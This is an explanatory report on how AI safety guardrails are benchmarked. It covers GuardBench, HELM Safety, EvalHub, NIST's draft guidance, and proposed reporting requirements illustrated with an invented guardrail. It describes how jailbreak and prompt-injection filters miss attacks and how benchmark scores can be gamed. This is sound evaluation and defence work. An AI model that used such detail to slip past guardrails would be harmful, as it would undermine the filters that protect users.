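GuardBench, a free Python library that Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez presented in 2024, provides an interface to 40 safety datasets. The tester supplies a function that takes a batch of conversations and returns the probability that each is unsafe. The library downloads the datasets, converts them to one format, passes the items to the function and calculates the scores. Two testers who run the same guardrail on the same version of the library therefore use the same items and formulas.

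The pooled datasets still differ in their labels, their share of harmful items and their mix of easy and hard ones. Bassani and Sanchez acknowledged that there was no generally accepted taxonomy of unsafe content. Calculating F1 also requires applying a threshold to the function's output, which favours guardrails whose probabilities happen to suit that threshold.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* filtered its four datasets and sorted their content into eight categories based on NIST's risk framework. Shared categories let readers compare results on a topic such as hate speech across datasets, but they don't determine which insults count as hate speech.

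An October 2025 update to GuardBench added four datasets and let testers choose from ten metrics, including the false positive rate. But the package had only about 30 downloads in one month of 2025, according to its *GuardBench* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Updates also make scores harder to compare. A guardrail with an average F1 of 0.80 on the first 40 datasets and 0.60 on the four new ones would drop to 0.78 overall without having changed, so a GuardBench score needs a version number.

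The project also has a public leaderboard that ranks guardrails by F1. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places. Those six models are from one family and probably share much of their training data, so their rankings are not independent. Guardrails from the same maker can also take many of the top places because their policy is close to that of several of the benchmark's datasets.

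### HELM Safety and EvalHub

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, tested 24 language models on a fixed set of five existing benchmarks and published all the results. A search for earlier results from developers and benchmark makers found full results for only 17 of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, and no results at all for 13 of the 24 models. Developers had been choosing which safety tests to report, and few chose the same ones.

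HELM Safety removes that choice by running every model on every test. It grades what the model writes, so it does not produce a score for guardrails. Another language model does the grading for four of the five benchmarks. Three of the four refusal datasets are also now nearly saturated.

A benchmark's name doesn't identify which items were used, so two scores on HarmBench may come from different tests. HELM Safety used 321 prompts from HarmBench, Ovalle and colleagues counted 239, and Berlin and Swanda labelled 392 HarmBench conversations.

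EvalHub, an open-source platform, standardises the procedure instead. Each of its benchmarks is a preset that specifies the datasets, how to process them and which metrics to record. For each dataset, a short configuration file identifies the prompt column, the label column and which labels mean "block" or "allow". Rob Geada used EvalHub in Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) to compare two guardrails on prompt injection and jailbreaks, one that searches for set text patterns and one that is a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

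| | Text patterns | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Harmful prompts blocked | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median delay | 13.7 ms | 45.2 ms |
| Delay exceeded by the slowest 5% of requests | 20.7 ms | 294 ms |

Anyone can repeat this comparison with a few commands, which is an improvement on a table in a paper. However, the preset also locks in some questionable choices. It includes harmless prompts so that a guardrail cannot get a perfect score by blocking everything, but the published figures imply that about 57% of its prompts are harmful. A guardrail that blocked everything would still be about 57% accurate, which is better than the pattern filter.

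The labels come unchanged from public datasets. One sample prompt labelled "jailbreak" is a template that asks for an answer ending in "- Shakespeare". Blocking it would prevent no obvious harm, yet every guardrail that lets it through loses a point. The comparison of delays also depends on which figure is used. The classifier is about three times as slow as the pattern filter at the median and 14 times as slow in the slowest 5% of cases.

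### Draft guidance and its critics

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. An international guide of July 2026 still cited the draft.

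Several of the draft's practices would also help with guardrails. For example, it suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item alongside the totals, which would let readers run paired tests that they can't run from a table of percentages. The draft does not specify a safety policy, a limit on false positives or the share of harmful items.

Two groups of critics wanted the guide to cover more than average accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of agents built on 14 models. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but the overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. The comment recommends running each task several times (the researchers used five), rewording the instructions, and reporting how severe the failures were.

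Their evidence is about agents, but the distinction also applies to guardrails. A single run cannot show whether a guardrail with 90% recall misses the same tenth of harmful prompts every time or a different tenth on each run. Developers can study a fixed set of missed prompts and correct the problem, but misses that change from run to run are much harder to fix.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other civil-society groups also signed, asks for benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and lending, and for separate results by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. An overall false positive rate can hide differences between groups. If a guardrail wrongly flags 14% of harmless messages from one group and 4% from everyone else, and that group sends a tenth of all harmless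 messages, the overall rate is 5%.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether several language models steered home buyers by race. In the raw data, its staff found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. They also warn that a company may withdraw the model used as the judge, which would break the test. A tester who has kept all the old outputs can have the new judge regrade them and measure how much the scores change.

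The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published its own guide in July 2026. The guide excludes safeguard testing, even tests that can be automated, such as refusal tests. Much of its advice is still useful for guardrails, including recording whether a model's safeguards were on or off, keeping full logs, numbering each version of a test and checking automated judges against human labels.

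The Network also recommends adjusting a system on one part of the data and reporting results on another, and suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test as a starting point. This is hard with small guardrail benchmarks. A quarter of 239 HarmBench prompts is about 60, and a recall of 90% measured on 60 prompts has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The guide says that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages, so a tester who only has to set a threshold could keep more for the final test.

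According to the same guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Two evaluations of a guardrail could meet these requirements and still follow different safety policies. In the United States, NIST has published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, part of a project to speed up the writing of formal standards.

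NIST's later drafts move away from a single common test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft known as AI 200-2, which sets out four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals ("TEVV" is short for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The organisation puts its system through a series of "events" that yield data on the qualities it cares about. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". Comments closed on 6 October. A further draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced in November, concerns uplift, the extent to which AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. ("SI" is the US administration's term for AI.)

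### NIST's tests on secret data

NIST also runs tests itself through its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which began in July 2026. Organisations can submit a dataset with a task, or a model to test. NIST runs the models on data that their developers have never seen and plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST (2026) plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, with timing that depends on capacity and interest.

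NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* does not yet have a guardrail test, which would avoid contamination and give every vendor the same metric. It started with results from one model on three tests, which use data on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. Language tasks may follow, and someone could offer a guardrail dataset. NIST warns against expecting results on the current tasks to carry over to new data.

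### What a standard would have to fix

The table lists 11 things that a standard for guardrail tests would have to fix or make testers report.

| Requirement | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested: the guardrail alone or with a named model, and the inputs it receives | A filter's recall does not determine the product's failure rate | A separate run for each main model |
| Policy text: the full rules behind the labels, and whether the guardrail received them | One item can have opposite labels under two policies | Writing clear rules and training annotators |
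| Item origin: who wrote and labelled the items, when and how | Contamination and differences in style change scores | New items for each edition |
| Prevalence: the share of harmful items in the test and in expected use | Precision and F1 depend on it | A labelled sample of real traffic, with privacy safeguards |
| Threshold rule: the same limit on false positives for every guardrail | Default thresholds differ in caution | Extra harmless items, and special treatment of services that return only a verdict |
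| Uncertainty: an interval for each rate, and the verdict on each item | Small gaps can be chance | More items |
| Difficulty: results by tier, with some items shared between editions | Easy items hide differences between guardrails | Running a panel of guardrails on every item |
| Attacker budget: tries per goal, skill, and what happens after a block | More tries raise the success rate | Repeated runs, and experts if the attacks adapt |
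| Judge error by system: misses and false alarms against human labels | A judge can make one system look worse than another | People have to read outputs from every system |
| Latency: typical and slow cases, hardware, load and mix of requests | An accurate guardrail may be too slow to use | Common hardware, and separate results for hosted services |
| Version and date: guardrail, model, policy, items and code | A change to any of them can change the score | Retesting after updates |

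Testers could meet several of these requirements now at almost no cost, because they already know which inputs the guardrail received, where the items came from, how many were harmful and which version they ran. A first standard could require this information with every published score. New items, difficulty tiers and checks on the judge need money and staff, so they may have to come later.

The same table works for hallucination detectors if the policy text defines both a hallucination and the unit that annotators label. For a method that changes the answers, counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions with the method on and off replace the prevalence and threshold rows.

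### The requirements filled in for one guardrail

Larch 2.1 is an invented guardrail that a bank wants to put in front of its customer-service chatbot. The figures below are also invented.

| Requirement | Larch 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Object tested | Input filter for single messages in English, tested alone and with chat model M |
| Policy text | The bank's 14 rules, supplied with each item |
| Item origin | 1,000 harmful messages by 12 writers and 4,000 harmless ones from customers who gave consent, each with three human labels |
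| Prevalence | 20% in the test, about 0.5% in use |
| Threshold rule | Flags at most 1% of a separate set of 2,000 harmless messages |
| Uncertainty | Recall 85%, give or take 2 points; false positive rate 1.2%, give or take 0.3 |
| Difficulty | Recall 95% on 600 direct messages, 70% on 400 indirect ones |
| Attacker budget | 200 goals, ten tries each, no suspension after a block; the judge reports success on 15% of goals |
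| Judge error by system | For this product, finds 90% of goals that were really reached and wrongly reports 5% of the others |
| Latency | Median 40 ms, 95th percentile 120 ms, with 20 requests at once on a named graphics card |
| Version and date | Larch 2.1, model M of October 2026, policy 3, item set 1.4, tested on 1 December 2026 |

An advertisement for Larch might give only its F1, which is 0.90 on this test. The bank can use the full entry to estimate how Larch would perform in use. Of 100,000 real messages, about 500 would be harmful, and Larch would catch 425 of them if they were like those in the test. It would also stop about 1,190 harmless messages, so only about 26% of the messages it stopped would be harmful. Its F1 at this prevalence would be 0.40. The bank can then calculate the expected cost from its own estimates of what a miss and a wrong block cost.

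Larch's false positive rate of 1.2% is slightly above the 1% limit, but this could happen even if the vendor did nothing wrong. Only about 20 of the 2,000 messages used to set the threshold scored above it, so a different 2,000 would have given a slightly different threshold.

The difficulty row shows that recall depends on how attacks are worded. If most real attackers write indirectly, the bank's recall will be closer to 70% than 85%. Correcting for the judge's error rates lowers the attack success rate from 15% to about 12%, since (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.12. This figure applies to Larch with model M, so the bank would need another run if it changed models.

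Labelling 5,000 messages three times each, at one minute per label, takes 250 hours. A large bank can afford this, but a small company that wants to screen messages on its website would probably need a test that somebody else had paid for.

### One test, one protocol or many tests

People who want a standard disagree about how much of it should be the same for everyone. One option is a universal test, with the same policy and test items for all guardrails. Another is a common protocol, with the same procedure for everyone but a policy and items supplied by each organisation. A third is to leave the whole design to each organisation.

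The main argument for a universal test is that vendors who choose their own datasets, thresholds and averages can pick favourable ones without reporting a false number. Kaiyom and colleagues argue that public, standardised results are vital for understanding the risks of models, and the many gaps they found in published results support this. A universal test is also the only kind that gives small buyers a ranking without requiring any work from them.

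A universal test has to adopt one policy, which will favour vendors whose policies are close to it. Competition for top scores can also distort development. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning. A guardrail vendor could put similar effort into matching the labels of a universal test, which would do little to help a buyer with different rules.

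Supporters of tailored tests start from those different rules. *Introducing any-guardrail* (2025), from Mozilla.ai, reports that one of the biggest complaints about guardrail models is that they don't work well in a company's own setting, for instance because their categories don't match its needs. The fair-housing groups make the related point that a well-made general benchmark for models can miss housing discrimination because nobody designed it to look for that.

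A tailored test can tell a buyer what it needs to know, but the result is of little use to anyone else. A vendor with ten customers may end up with ten scores from ten different tests. Buyers also need expertise to design a good test, and if they ask the vendor for help, the vendor regains the influence that a standard was meant to remove.

Under a common protocol, a bank and a hospital would use different rules and messages, but would set thresholds, check judges and report uncertainty in the same way. Artificial Analysis moves towards this approach by recommending that future benchmarks measure how well a guardrail applies whatever policy it is given, since no single set of labels suits every product.

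This makes each result easier to interpret, but it does not make the numbers comparable. To compare a guardrail the bank tested with one the hospital tested, someone would have to run both on the same test or link the two tests through shared items.

The choice between these options depends largely on whether a guardrail that does well under one policy also does well under others. If it does, a universal test would serve most buyers. The results so far suggest that it often doesn't. WildGuard beats Llama Guard 3 on Aegis but loses to it on OpenAI Moderation, and several guardrails with good general scores did very badly on Roblox's rules. However, those guardrails were mostly applying their makers' policies. Rankings might be steadier among guardrails that take the policy as an input.

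Researchers could test this by running ten such guardrails under the policies of, say, eight organisations and measuring how closely the rankings agree. A rank correlation of 0.9 between policies would be a strong argument for a universal test, and 0.3 a strong argument against one.

Until someone does this, a common protocol with a small shared set of items seems safest. The shared set would contain requests that nearly every policy forbids and harmless requests that nearly every policy allows. It would set a minimum for all guardrails and link the local tests. It would need harder items than HarmBench's blunt prompts, which barely distinguish the better guardrails.

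### Secret items and outside scrutiny

Vendors also have most reason to train on the shared items, so the organisers would want to keep them secret. Outsiders then couldn't check the items for mistakes, as they can check MultiJail for bad translations. If 5% of the items labelled harmful were really harmless, a perfect guardrail would get a recall of 95%, and its vendor could not show that the labels were wrong.

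Test items are also harder to keep secret when the guardrail is a hosted service. A tester can run an open guardrail on a private computer, but has to send all prompts for a hosted one to the vendor's servers, where the vendor could store them. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of commercial AI systems, argues that evaluations have to protect the privacy of both sides and that current methods do too little to protect the evaluators.

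*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a possible solution that Google DeepMind tried with two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the test ran inside secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer whose contents the operator is not supposed to be able to read. Each side submitted its material and approved what would run. The evaluators could not see the Gemini model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the evaluators' prompts or the responses.

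The same method could protect secret items in a test of a hosted guardrail. The pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the enclaves' technical guarantees. The public still couldn't check the labels, because enclaves hide the items from everyone except the evaluator.

A vendor that can submit without limit can learn about secret test items from the scores alone. If it submits 20 equally good versions of a guardrail, and each measured recall has an independent error with a standard error of 1.1 points, the best of the 20 would on average score about two points above its true recall. A standard would therefore have to limit the number of submissions and publish all the results.

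Most of a test can be public even if its items are secret. The organisers can publish the policy, the instructions to annotators, the scoring code and a random sample of items. They can also let a second organisation check more of the labels in private. If it checks 300 random items and finds 15 wrong labels, the error rate is about 5%, give or take 2.5 points, and readers can allow for that when two guardrails have similar scores. After a year or two, the organisers can replace the items and publish the old ones, so that outsiders can check past results in full. To do this, they need a steady supply of new items that are about as hard as the old ones.

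### Who should run the test

Vendors know their products best and have paid for much of the existing work. They also tend to notice what existing benchmarks leave out. *CircleGuardBench*, for example, was introduced to measure detection, jailbreak resistance, false positives and response time together. But a vendor that designs a test can hardly avoid favouring its own idea of harm, even if it runs the test honestly.

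Universities and individual researchers have less to gain from a particular ranking, but they have trouble keeping a benchmark up to date. HELM Safety and GuardBench were both useful when they appeared, but a benchmark needs new items, new guardrails and corrections every year, and researchers get more credit for starting a new benchmark than for maintaining an old one. Although GuardBench is linked to a public institution through Bassani, who works at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, he is the only author named in its documentation.

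A government body such as NIST can offer neutrality, secure storage and steady funding, but it may not be open. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US administration declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing of AI models, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit by a nonprofit. Kaiyom and colleagues similarly complained that the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute published results for five models without naming them.

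Several organisations could share the work. A public body could store the items and run the tests, while independent researchers checked the labels and the judge. Vendors would supply the settings for their own guardrails, as Artificial Analysis let them do through their documentation, and would have the right to dispute individual labels. Buyers with unusual rules would still need a local test, but they could reuse the public body's code and shared items.
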